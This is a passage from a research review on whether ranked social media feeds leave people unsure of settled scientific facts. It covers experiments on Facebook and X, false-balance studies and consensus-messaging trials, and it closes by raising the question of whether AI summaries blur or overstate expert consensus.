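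Deliberate propaganda shows the same pattern. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian accounts during the 2016 election. It found no meaningful relationship between seeing more of these accounts and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

The people who see a lot of such content also seem to want it. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led users to videos from extremist channels, and many viewers came from links on other sites or already subscribed to the channels. Budak and colleagues also describe an experiment in which bots started from real people's viewing histories, followed YouTube's recommendations, and ended up watching less partisan material than the people had. When Parler, a social network popular with the far right, went offline in January 2021, its users got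 their fringe content from similar sites instead.

A small share of a platform's users can still be a lot of people. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 53 million accounts received nearly 80% of all such content. Those accounts are 23% of Facebook's adult US users, too many to call a fringe. For the most exposed 2.5%, or nearly six million accounts, such sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content that came from pages and groups. Budak and colleagues want platforms to measure what this group sees and regulators to hold platforms accountable for it.

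The figures also leave out most of what could mislead people about a settled question. They count only sources that fact-checkers or researchers have identified, so they miss false posts from unlisted sources, as well as posts that are true but unrepresentative. This gap may be large. UTS cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of everything the fact-checkers caught. The concentration argument is strong against the claim that ordinary people's feeds are full of lies, but it does little to rebut the argument about selection.

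Demand is hard to separate from supply for a similar reason. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations depend on what people have watched, which depends on earlier recommendations. Someone who subscribes to an anti-vaccine channel today clearly wants to watch it, but the subscription doesn't show where that interest came from.

### Disputes older than the feed

Budak and colleagues point out that opposition to vaccines is as old as vaccination, so feeds can't have created it. They make the same point about the yellow vest protests in France, which the press attributed to Facebook although the French have been protesting in the streets since the Revolution. People who use social media more express more hostility towards the other party. But when researchers followed the same people over time, hostility predicted later media use, but not the reverse.

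The age of a dispute doesn't show that feeds have little effect, since it might have died out sooner without a platform that kept showing it to people. To measure the effect, we would need to know how many people would reject vaccines today if feeds didn't exist, and Budak and colleagues say that nobody knows. They also report one result that favours the critics. People in a US study who left Facebook became less divided on policy issues, although their feelings about the other party stayed the same. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, however, leaving Facebook made people think worse of other groups.

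### Doubting too much instead of believing too much

Some sceptics think that doubting true news is a bigger problem than believing false news, which is the usual public concern about feeds. They reason that nearly all the news people see is true, so even a little unwarranted doubt produces many errors. Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made an argument of this kind in 2022.

Budak and colleagues report that about 6% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election were to untrustworthy ones. Yet Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Suppose 6% of the news items someone sees are false. A person who believes every item completely has an average Brier score of 0.06 (lower is better). A person who accepts the 65% estimate, and so gives every item a 35% chance of being true, scores 0.94 × 0.65² + 0.06 × 0.35² = 0.40, almost seven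 times as bad.

The comparison can overstate the harm of suspicion because it counts every item equally, and one false belief about a vaccine can do more harm than doubts about fifty forgettable stories. People are probably not equally suspicious of all news either, and someone who says that most news is false may be thinking of the other side's news. Even so, the argument is relevant to this report's question, because a person who doubts everything will also doubt settled findings. It also suggests that exaggerated warnings about misinformation could add to the doubt, which would be awkward for critics of social media. Budak and colleagues mention the risk that such exaggeration lowers public trust.

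If doubt is the larger problem, adding good information should help more than removing bad information. The evidence so far is consistent with that. Removing untrustworthy sources in the fourth Meta experiment had no measurable benefit, and removing reshared posts left people knowing less. In the experiment reported in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, social media users who were given an incentive to follow news improved on all three. These results show that more news can help, but not that people doubt true news more often than they believe false news. Showing that would take a count of both kinds of error.

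Li and colleagues ran two surveys of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic, and questioned the same people several times in each. They also tracked the social media use of 624 people in the first survey and 1,010 in the second. Before each round, they chose widely shared news stories, some true and some false, then asked people to rate a claim from each. People scored about 0.75 on average at telling true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their scores had no significant relation to their tracked time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram.

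This is reasonable evidence against a large effect on credulity, although the study wasn't an experiment and provides little information about the small group that sees the most falsehoods. It is weaker evidence about doubt, because the score measures how well people separate true claims from false ones, regardless of how readily they believe claims in general. Someone who became equally more suspicious of both kinds would keep the same score while growing less sure of the true ones.

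## Why experiments on feeds reach different answers

Sceptics rely heavily on the Meta experiments, in which three months on a different feed left people's political attitudes largely unchanged. Two later experiments on X found that ranking can change what people think or feel about politics. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers changed different things and measured different outcomes. All of these experiments mainly measured opinions and feelings, not beliefs about settled facts.

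### Turning X's ranking on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues report an experiment they ran without X's help in the summer of 2023. The survey company YouGov recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them finished the study. The researchers asked whether each person already used X's ranked feed or its chronological one, randomly assigned everyone to one of the two, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

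This let the researchers test the effects of turning the ranking off and turning it on separately. About 76% of participants had started on the ranked feed, X's default, and roughly half of them had to turn it off. The other 24%, or 1,206 people, had started on the chronological feed, and roughly half of them had to turn the ranking on. The researchers compared each group of switchers with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

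| Opinion at the end | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

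Turning the ranking on raised these three figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points. It also shifted Gauthier and colleagues' combined index of all their policy and current-events questions by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

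Turning the ranking off had no detectable effect, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other. The estimated effect on the index was 0.02, still in the conservative direction, and the published P value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If leaving the ranked feed had reversed a shift of 0.12, the researchers would almost certainly have detected it.

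The conservative direction of the shift in opinions probably had more to do with X in 2023 than with engagement-based ranking in general. X's ranking favoured conservative posts, and the shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the shift was a by-product of amplifying whatever political content was most engaging, and that the same process could favour other views elsewhere.

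### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the effects differed because people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. Posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the ranking off doesn't remove them.

The researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the ranked feed and 22% in the chronological feed, while news organizations wrote 11% in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological feed. People who turned the ranking on became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts, but no more likely to follow liberal ones or news outlets. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who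 had never switched. Turning the ranking off didn't significantly change which kinds of accounts people followed.

The table above fits this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had turned the ranking on held much the same views as those who had started on it, and the views of people who had turned it off hadn't moved back. Judging by these figures, the effect may also level off within weeks, which would ease the worry that small effects build up over years. But people had chosen their own starting feeds, so long-time users of the ranked feed may have had similar views for other reasons.

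The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence that opinions changed. Only 556 of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed, and the interval around the 3.7-point increase runs from 0.5 to 7.0. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to keep or drop newly followed accounts, so opinions might have persisted simply because people had made up their minds. The explanation also seems to have come after the result, since the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) describes the asymmetry as "very surprising at first".

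Even the main result depends on a small group. About 600 people turned the ranking on, so the 5.5-point increase in those who called the Trump investigations unacceptable amounts to a little over 30 people. This group was also unusual because they had chosen the chronological feed over the default. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news. Weighting the two groups to match on characteristics like these didn't change the results. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

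This self-selection doesn't undermine the finding that turning the ranking on changed opinions, because the users who had to switch were chosen at random. But the other three-quarters of users may not have reacted the same way when they first saw the ranked feed. If they didn't, turning it off may have had no earlier effect to undo.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Another way to test ranking is to keep the ranked feed and move only one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, using a browser extension that reordered people's ranked feeds on X before they appeared. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

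A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and biased evaluation of politicized facts. It flagged posts with at least four, which made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the reordering began.

The study took place during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. For the first three days the extension only recorded what they saw, and for the next seven it changed the feeds of those in the treatment groups. In one trial, with 727 people, it moved flagged posts far down the feed. In a parallel trial, with 529 people, it added flagged posts from other participants' feeds. Each trial had its own control group, whose feeds kept X's ranking.

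The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Either result alone would be weak, since both intervals nearly reach zero, but together they are more convincing because the researchers had predicted both directions. If the true effects are the same size, pooling them gives about 2.3 degrees, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.8.

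Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, as 74% reported noticing no effect on their experience of X. The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

One of the two trials cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%, yet participants' feelings changed by about the same amount in both. Perhaps adding hostile posts has a larger effect than removing them. Nyhan and colleagues suspected the same might be true of like-minded posts on Facebook. The intervals are wide enough that chance could also explain the similar results.

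Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift to about three years of change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. This comparison describes the size of the shift, but nobody measured how long it lasts. Participants' anger and sadness changed while they scrolled, but the survey afterwards showed no significant effect on either. Becker (2025) argues in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* that such shifts become substantial when they apply to millions of users over months or years, but that depends on whether they last.

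Ranking hostile posts lower might also reduce engagement on a platform. The early version of the paper reported no significant change in engagement, but The Decoder reports that people whose feeds ranked these posts lower spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

### Which differences could explain the results

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
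| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | No significant change in political attitudes or affective polarization |
| X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No significant change in opinions or affective polarization |
| X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, no significant change in affective polarization |
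| X, 2024 | Ranked, with hostile political posts moved down | 7 days, after a 3-day baseline | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| X, 2024 | Ranked, with hostile political posts added | 7 days, after a 3-day baseline | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |

Turning off the ranking changed little in experiments on Meta's platforms and on X. The Meta researchers had no group that switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one, so they can't tell whether Facebook's ranking never influenced its users' opinions or influenced them years earlier in ways that a chronological feed couldn't undo.

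The direction of the switch can't explain why hostility towards the other party changed in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment but not in Gauthier and colleagues'. Sample size doesn't explain it well either. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the 2.3-degree shift in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is about 0.11 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues' estimate for turning the ranking on appears precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. However, their measure combined affective polarization with party identification, so it might have hidden a change in one of them.

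Differences in what the feeds contained are a better explanation. Switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one changes many things at once, including the amounts of news and entertainment. A chronological feed can also still be full of hostile posts from accounts the user follows. Piccardi and colleagues instead left most of the feed alone and removed nearly all the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. They also accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened.

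The timing of the measurements may also explain some of the difference. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings during the week and on the day after it. According to Milli and colleagues, the Meta researchers measured affective polarization between two weeks and three months after they changed the feeds. A reaction that wears off within two weeks, as people get used to a new feed, would show up in the X experiment but not in Meta's.

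Nobody can yet separate the effects of platform, year and owner. The Meta experiments took place during an election, when the company was taking emergency measures against false claims, while those on X took place after Elon Musk bought it. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that what was true of Twitter four years ago may not apply to X today.

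Experts also disagree about whether the results conflict. Quattrociocchi calls Gauthier and colleagues' findings complementary to Meta's. An expert commenting on Piccardi and colleagues' study, also for Science Media Centre Spain, says that it directly challenges Meta's results. The first view seems closer to the evidence, because a large cut in hostile posts can warm people's feelings even if a chronological feed leaves them unchanged.

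### What turning off profiling can undo

These results matter for laws that let people opt out of personalized ranking. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (text reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*). *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes this as roughly a version that is not personalized. Article 38 doesn't require this version to be chronological, so a list of the posts most popular with everyone might comply while still ranking by engagement.

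If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, a right to opt out does little for people who have already spent years on a ranked feed. It might do more if new users started on the feed that doesn't use profiling, or if people who opted out could easily review the accounts they had followed because of recommendations. The experiment offers only indirect support for these ideas, because it included no new X users. People who opt out may also see more posts from untrustworthy sources, as happened on Facebook in 2020.

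An opt-out also has no effect if people can't find it or can't keep it on. In April 2025, GFF (2025), a German civil rights organization, complained that Meta made choosing its non-algorithmic feed counter-intuitive and prevented users from setting it as the default. Yet Meta's auditors had found the option "directly and easily accessible", according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of audit reports. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has made a similar complaint about YouTube. In September 2026, the EU's data protection board (EDPB) adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which say platforms should present the options equally, not nudge people towards the option based on profiling, and stop collecting data to profile a user while the non-profiled option is on.

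Letting users opt out of a ranked feed could still change public debate, even if it doesn't change the opinions of those who opt out. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models Italian Twitter using retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. The model estimates which posts each user saw and then how likely the user was to retweet them, so the researchers could change the feed while keeping users' habits the same. Giving every simulated user a chronological feed increased the overlap between the audiences of different politicians and outlets in every run. Giving one to only a random 10% of users increased the overlap in 86% of runs.

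But the model gives less reason for optimism about Article 38 than these figures suggest. Its chronological feed shows people only accounts they retweeted the month before, so they can't discover new ones, and Gauthier and colleagues think that discovery is the process that matters. Pisani and colleagues also point out that people who opt out in real life aren't a random 10%. Finally, two people can follow the same news outlets and still disagree about what is true.

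European regulators can also act on the ranked feed itself, which matters because most people are likely to keep it. Articles 34 and 35 of the same law require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the European Commission's preliminary finding, published on November 6, 2026, that TikTok had failed to do this for the "rabbit hole" effect of its feed. That case is about repeated videos on subjects such as sadness and body image, not false or confusing claims.

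### An experiment that would settle the matter

The most informative experiment would randomly assign people who are new to a platform to a ranked or chronological feed from the first day. After six months, researchers would switch half of each group to the other feed. Among those leaving the ranked feed, they would randomly assign some to keep the accounts they had followed and others to return to the list they had before recommendations began. If followed accounts explain why opinions persist, opinions should drift back only among people with the old list.

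To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 6,300 people in each. With 1,100 in each, the smallest difference they could detect with the same probability is about 0.12, the size of the shift on X. Assigning each community to a single feed would require even more people, but it could also detect effects that spread between friends and changes in what people post.

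Each way of running such a study has drawbacks. A platform can supply enough people, but only if it agrees to take part. A browser extension needs no permission, but the one Piccardi and colleagues used worked only on desktop computers and couldn't draw on X's full stock of posts. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) recommends open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build working feeds for real users. Researchers could control the ranking there without a company's approval, but their results wouldn't show what happens on Facebook or TikTok, which have different users and posts.

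The choice of survey questions matters as much as the design, because the opinions and feelings that changed on X can't be scored as correct or incorrect. Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw more posts with biased evaluations of politicized facts ended up feeling colder towards the other party, but they did not analyse whether those people came to believe the claims in the posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a six-month trial on several platforms described in a later section, did include political knowledge among its main outcomes. To test beliefs about settled questions, researchers would also need to ask, for example, how likely people think it is that humans are causing the current warming and what share of climate scientists they think agree.

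## Whether people are left unsure of settled facts

Most experiments on feeds measured political opinions and feelings. Evidence about doubt over settled facts comes mainly from other research, including tests of two-sided news stories, studies that paid people to leave Facebook, and long-running polls. Together, these show that many people misjudge what experts think and that some remain unsure of facts the experts agree on. They provide much less evidence about whether feed ranking is a cause.

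### One expert on each side

The clearest experimental results are on how false balance affects people's sense of whether experts agree. In several studies by Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and colleagues, people read newspaper articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Those whose article also included claims that the link exists were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and thought experts disagreed more. But these readers had little other information, so they might reasonably have taken a two-sided article as a sign that experts were split.

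In one experiment in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) gave 393 Americans each a statement about economics and showed them the actual percentages of a panel of prominent economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% rejected this. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

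Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read a short comment from one economist on each side, labeled to show which one agreed with the statement. Everyone then answered three questions about how much the panel agreed. One question asked for the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion, and participants could work out the correct answer from the percentages. For the carbon tax, that chance is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%.

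The comments made people see less agreement on the statements that most economists accepted, but had little effect on the statements that divided economists. People who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments did not significantly change how much agreement people saw. The result was weaker for the third question, which asked how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement, and the difference there could easily have been due to chance.

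Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten unnamed films and estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read extracts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Reading the extracts made them slightly worse at separating good films from mediocre ones, by 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when they had to rate each extract first, which suggests that it depends on how closely people read the extracts.

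Reading the extracts changed people's scores only slightly. In the first experiment, people who read them gave the good films an average of 88.4, against 90.0 for people who saw only the counts. Their general impression changed much more. In the third experiment, people who had read opposing extracts rated the critics' agreement more than a standard deviation lower. Part of that gap may simply reflect the ten pairs of conflicting reviews they had just read. Still, readers seem able to use the numbers fairly well and yet feel that the experts disagree.

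Few people have strong feelings about surge pricing for taxis, so Koehler's results might not apply to disputes in which people have already taken sides. Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of the expert consensus even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference.

Stating where the evidence lies does help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement emphasizing the broader expert consensus. Earlier studies that Koehler reviews found the same for vaccines, and one found that numbers worked better alongside a photograph of scientists in the majority. A vague phrase such as "one of the few who disagrees" didn't fully remove the effect of balanced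 coverage.

These experiments imitate a news story, but a feed could produce something similar. Suppose 97% of scientists' posts about the cause of warming accept that humans are responsible and 3% reject it. A ranker would have to show each rejection about 32 times as often as each acceptance to make the two equally common in a feed. But Koehler's readers saw only one comment from each side, so a single prominent objection under each news story could be enough to have a similar effect.

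Participants in Koehler's economics experiment answered with the comments still on the screen, so their answers don't show whether the impression lasts. He suggests testing whether showing comments in proportion to expert opinion would reduce the distortion. A platform could run that test more easily than a newspaper because it already chooses the order of the comments.

### From what experts think to what people believe

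Researchers test how much perceived consensus affects people's own beliefs by telling them the true level of expert agreement and seeing what else changes.

The broadest trial is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, which Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published in 2024. They told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. This made people's estimates of the consensus more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations, but strengthened their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. It worked better on people who leaned right or had less trust in climate scientists, partly because they had larger misperceptions to correct.

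If false balance works in reverse, it should also change beliefs much less than it changes perceived consensus. In the 27-country trial, beliefs changed at most about a fifth as much as perceived consensus did. At that ratio, a feed that lowered perceived consensus by half a standard deviation would lower belief by about 0.1 standard deviations, or 3 percentage points if people's confidence in the claim has a standard deviation of 30 points. The effect could be larger for people who hear about a subject only from their feeds, or smaller for those who made up their minds long ago.

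Trials on vaccines suggest a stronger link, though the evidence is thinner. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015), 163 people read messages about medical scientists' agreement and 43 did not. Those who read the messages believed less strongly that vaccines cause autism, with an average rating of 2.15 against 3.07. They estimated scientific agreement at 90%. The control group estimated it at 84%, so they didn't think medical scientists were evenly split either. Because the control group was small, the published standard errors are compatible with a true gap in perceived agreement of between under 1 point and about 11.

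During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in the Czech Republic greatly underestimated how many doctors trusted the vaccines. Vojtěch Bartoš, Michal Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors for *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022) and found that 90% trusted them. In a representative sample of the public, the most common guess was 50%. Telling people the real figure led to a lasting increase in vaccination over the next nine months. This shows that such a mistake can affect what people do, particularly when they face a decision that depends on it. Bartoš and colleagues suspected that media reports had exaggerated the controversy among doctors, but their trial didn't test where the mistake came from.

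People shown a single message in a survey also don't see opposing claims, but in a feed they may see a consensus statement and an objection to it within seconds of each other. Other experiments have found that competing claims can cancel the effect of a consensus statement, and that warning people about those claims in advance offers some protection.

### What people lose and gain by leaving Facebook

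Experiments that pay people to leave a platform come closer to measuring how it affects their knowledge. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left knew less about the news and were less politically polarized.

The two results are compatible because people can learn what happened from a feed that also pushes them towards opposite views of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a platform's users believe a true claim at 95% and half at 65%. Their average Brier score is 0.06. If they all leave the platform and end up at 70%, they no longer disagree, but their average score rises to 0.09, which means they are less accurate. In the experiment, the knowledge and polarization questions covered different things, so people could also have forgotten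 who won a vote while softening their views on immigration.

The larger 2020 experiment, described earlier, offered people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and offered a control group $25 to stay off for one week. Participants were then tested on whether they could tell real recent events from plausible invented ones. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that news knowledge fell by 0.098 standard deviations among people who left Facebook, a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. Those who had left were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court.

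People who left Facebook don't seem to have made up for the lost news elsewhere. People in the control group whose phones the researchers tracked spent about 43 minutes a day on Facebook. Leaving it added about 10 minutes a day on Instagram and other social apps and 1 minute on news apps. People who left also reported getting slightly less political information from television and news websites. Facebook may have been supplying some of those outlets' stories, or people may have paid less attention to politics without it.

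Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced the gap between the parties' opinions on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. In 2020, leaving it barely changed polarization, and the estimates ruled out any change larger than 0.04 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that political news from other sources may have been so plentiful during a presidential election that leaving Facebook made little difference, or that the results may differ because the two studies asked about different issues.

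The study also tested whether people could tell true statements from false ones circulating about subjects such as COVID-19 and election fraud. People who left Facebook scored 0.042 standard deviations higher, but the difference did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Those who left believed three of the false statements less, including the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast in the 2020 election. But leaving had no significant effect on whether people agreed that US elections are conducted without fraud, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the change in belief about fraudulent ballots.

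Leaving Facebook didn't affect belief in any of the true statements. If Facebook had been making people doubt them, a break might have restored some confidence, so this result counts against the idea that Facebook spreads general doubt. However, five extra weeks away may be too short to undo years of use. The statements also came from recent news stories, and beliefs about long-settled science could respond differently, probably more slowly.

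### Unsure, opposed or wrong about experts

Polls suggest that all three kinds of error are common, but on different questions. The figures below are for US adults. The climate figures come from the long-running survey by Yale and George Mason universities, and the vaccine figures from Gallup.

| Belief | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is mostly caused by humans | 47% (2010) | About 60% (2025) |
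| More than 90% of climate scientists think humans are causing it | About 10% (2015) | About 20% (2025) |
| Vaccines cause autism | 6% (2015) | 13% (2024) |
| Vaccines do not cause autism | 41% (2015) | 36% (2024) |
| Unsure whether vaccines cause autism | 52% (2015) | 51% (2024) |
| It is extremely important to vaccinate children: Democrats | 67% (2019) | 63% (2024) |
| It is extremely important to vaccinate children: Republicans | 52% (2019) | 26% (2024) |

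The table most strongly supports the claim that people misjudge how much experts agree. Only about one American in five knows how strongly climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, which means many people who accept this themselves must underestimate how many scientists do. False-balance experiments show one way this could happen. But the share of Americans who know the level of agreement has roughly doubled since 2015, when ranked feeds were already common.

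Uncertainty is most obvious on the settled question of whether vaccines cause autism. About half of Americans said they were unsure in 2015, and about half still did nine years later. It isn't clear that anyone caused this doubt. Some people who say they are unsure have probably weighed conflicting claims, while others have never thought about the question. A poll that offers "unsure" as a choice can't distinguish between these groups, or between someone who gives the link a 5% chance but doesn't want to sound certain and someone who gives it 50%.

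Climate change is the better example of firm disagreement. In Gallup polls from the early 2020s, close to nine in ten Democrats blamed human activity for warming, compared with about a third of Republicans. The evidence that these views are firm is still incomplete, because most polls record which answer people choose but not how likely they think it is. They count a Republican who is 55% sure that warming has natural causes the same as one who is 95% sure.

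### Feeds, parties and official advice

Belief in human-caused warming has risen since 2010, as ranked feeds spread. If the feeds were the main cause of doubt about settled questions, acceptance should have fallen over that time, and on most subjects. The party gap on climate is also older than most ranked feeds. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap documented it widening in Gallup polls between 2001 and 2010, and Twitter didn't begin ranking its main timeline until 2016. Feeds might have slowed the rise in acceptance or kept the gap open, but they can't have started the gap.

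The timing of the decline in support for vaccines fits the pandemic and party politics better than it fits ranked feeds. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of people who called childhood vaccination extremely important fell by half among Republicans and by 4 points among Democrats, though supporters of both parties used ranked feeds throughout. COVID-19 vaccine mandates were introduced during that period, and Republican politicians attacked them while Democratic politicians mostly defended them. Feeds could have deepened the split by showing Republicans more of those attacks, so party leaders and feeds may both have contributed.

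Changes in official advice came too late to explain this decline. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became US health secretary in February 2025. That November, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that the claim that vaccines don't cause autism is not "evidence-based". The change did not remove the studies that had found no link. But polls taken since then will be harder to interpret, because people who say they are unsure may be repeating what a government agency told them.

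False claims also spread without ranking. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, which reports a WhatsApp experiment in several countries, describes messaging platforms as major hubs of misinformation, even though information on them travels through personal and group chats. Someone who reads in a family chat that vaccines cause autism may later see the same claim in a ranked feed, and researchers can't tell from a poll which one influenced that person's belief.

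Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026), in *The Elite Effect*, tried to separate the effect of politicians' presence in the feed from that of other content. Participants read their X timelines through a special app for four weeks during the 2024 US election campaign. The app hid posts by leading politicians and other political elites from one group, and hid posts either by or mentioning those people from another. A control group saw its usual timeline.

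Both changes reduced how much low-credibility material people saw. According to the supplement by Jaidka and colleagues, belief in political rumors was about 0.42 standard deviations lower in both groups than in the control group. Knowledge of recent US events was higher by 0.28 in the first group and 0.24 in the second, and affective polarization didn't change significantly. These effects are several times larger than those of leaving Facebook, which reduced news knowledge instead of improving it. This may be because politicians' posts are unusually misleading and removing them leaves the useful news in place.

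It could also mean that the comparison was flawed. About half the participants dropped out, leaving 648. Before the experiment began, those assigned to the first treatment were already about 0.3 standard deviations ahead of the control group on international news knowledge, and the gap was much wider on a test with headlines and pictures. Random assignment rarely produces gaps that large in groups of this size, so the experiment needs to be repeated with fewer dropouts before it can support strong conclusions.

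The scoring also counted doubt as error. People got credit for spotting a false rumor only if they called it "definitely false", so "probably false" was marked wrong. People whose timelines had changed became less confident in their judgments of headlines with pictures, by 0.34 to 0.39 standard deviations. They may have become both more accurate and less confident, which a single misinformation score would not show.

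### Tying doubt to ranking

Researchers could test the effect of ranking alone by reordering the posts a platform would normally show about a settled question. One group would keep the platform's order. Another would see posts accepting and rejecting the finding in roughly the proportion that experts accept and reject it, as Koehler suggested for comments. A third could see the newest posts first.

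Each person would then give a probability that the claim is true and estimate the percentage of experts who accept it. Researchers should ask both questions before the change, after several weeks and again a few months later. If ranking leaves people unsure, more of the probabilities they give will move towards 50%. If it polarizes people, the probabilities will move towards 0% and 100%. If it only misleads people about experts, their estimates of expert agreement will fall without a change in the probabilities.

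An effect on perceived expert consensus would be much easier to detect than an effect on belief. Researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If beliefs move a fifth as far, as in the most favorable result from the 27-country trial, the difference in belief would be 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 9,800 people per group. A study with a few hundred participants could therefore find that a feed misleads people about what experts think, but miss a real change in belief.

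*Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a plan for a larger study, in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries would cut their social media use for two weeks. News knowledge is one of its four main outcomes, and it will compare countries by income, inequality and democracy. The results could show whether the American findings on leaving Facebook hold elsewhere. The study would be more useful here if it included questions about vaccines and climate scientists, but like the Facebook experiments, it can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of everything else on the platform.

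## Whether AI summaries blur settled questions or close open ones

Critics of AI summaries worry about two opposite errors. A language model trained to suit a wide range of users might hedge on a settled question, or give equal space to the finding and its rejection. It might also compress patchy evidence into one confident paragraph, leading readers to think an open question is settled. The same system could make both errors, each on different questions.

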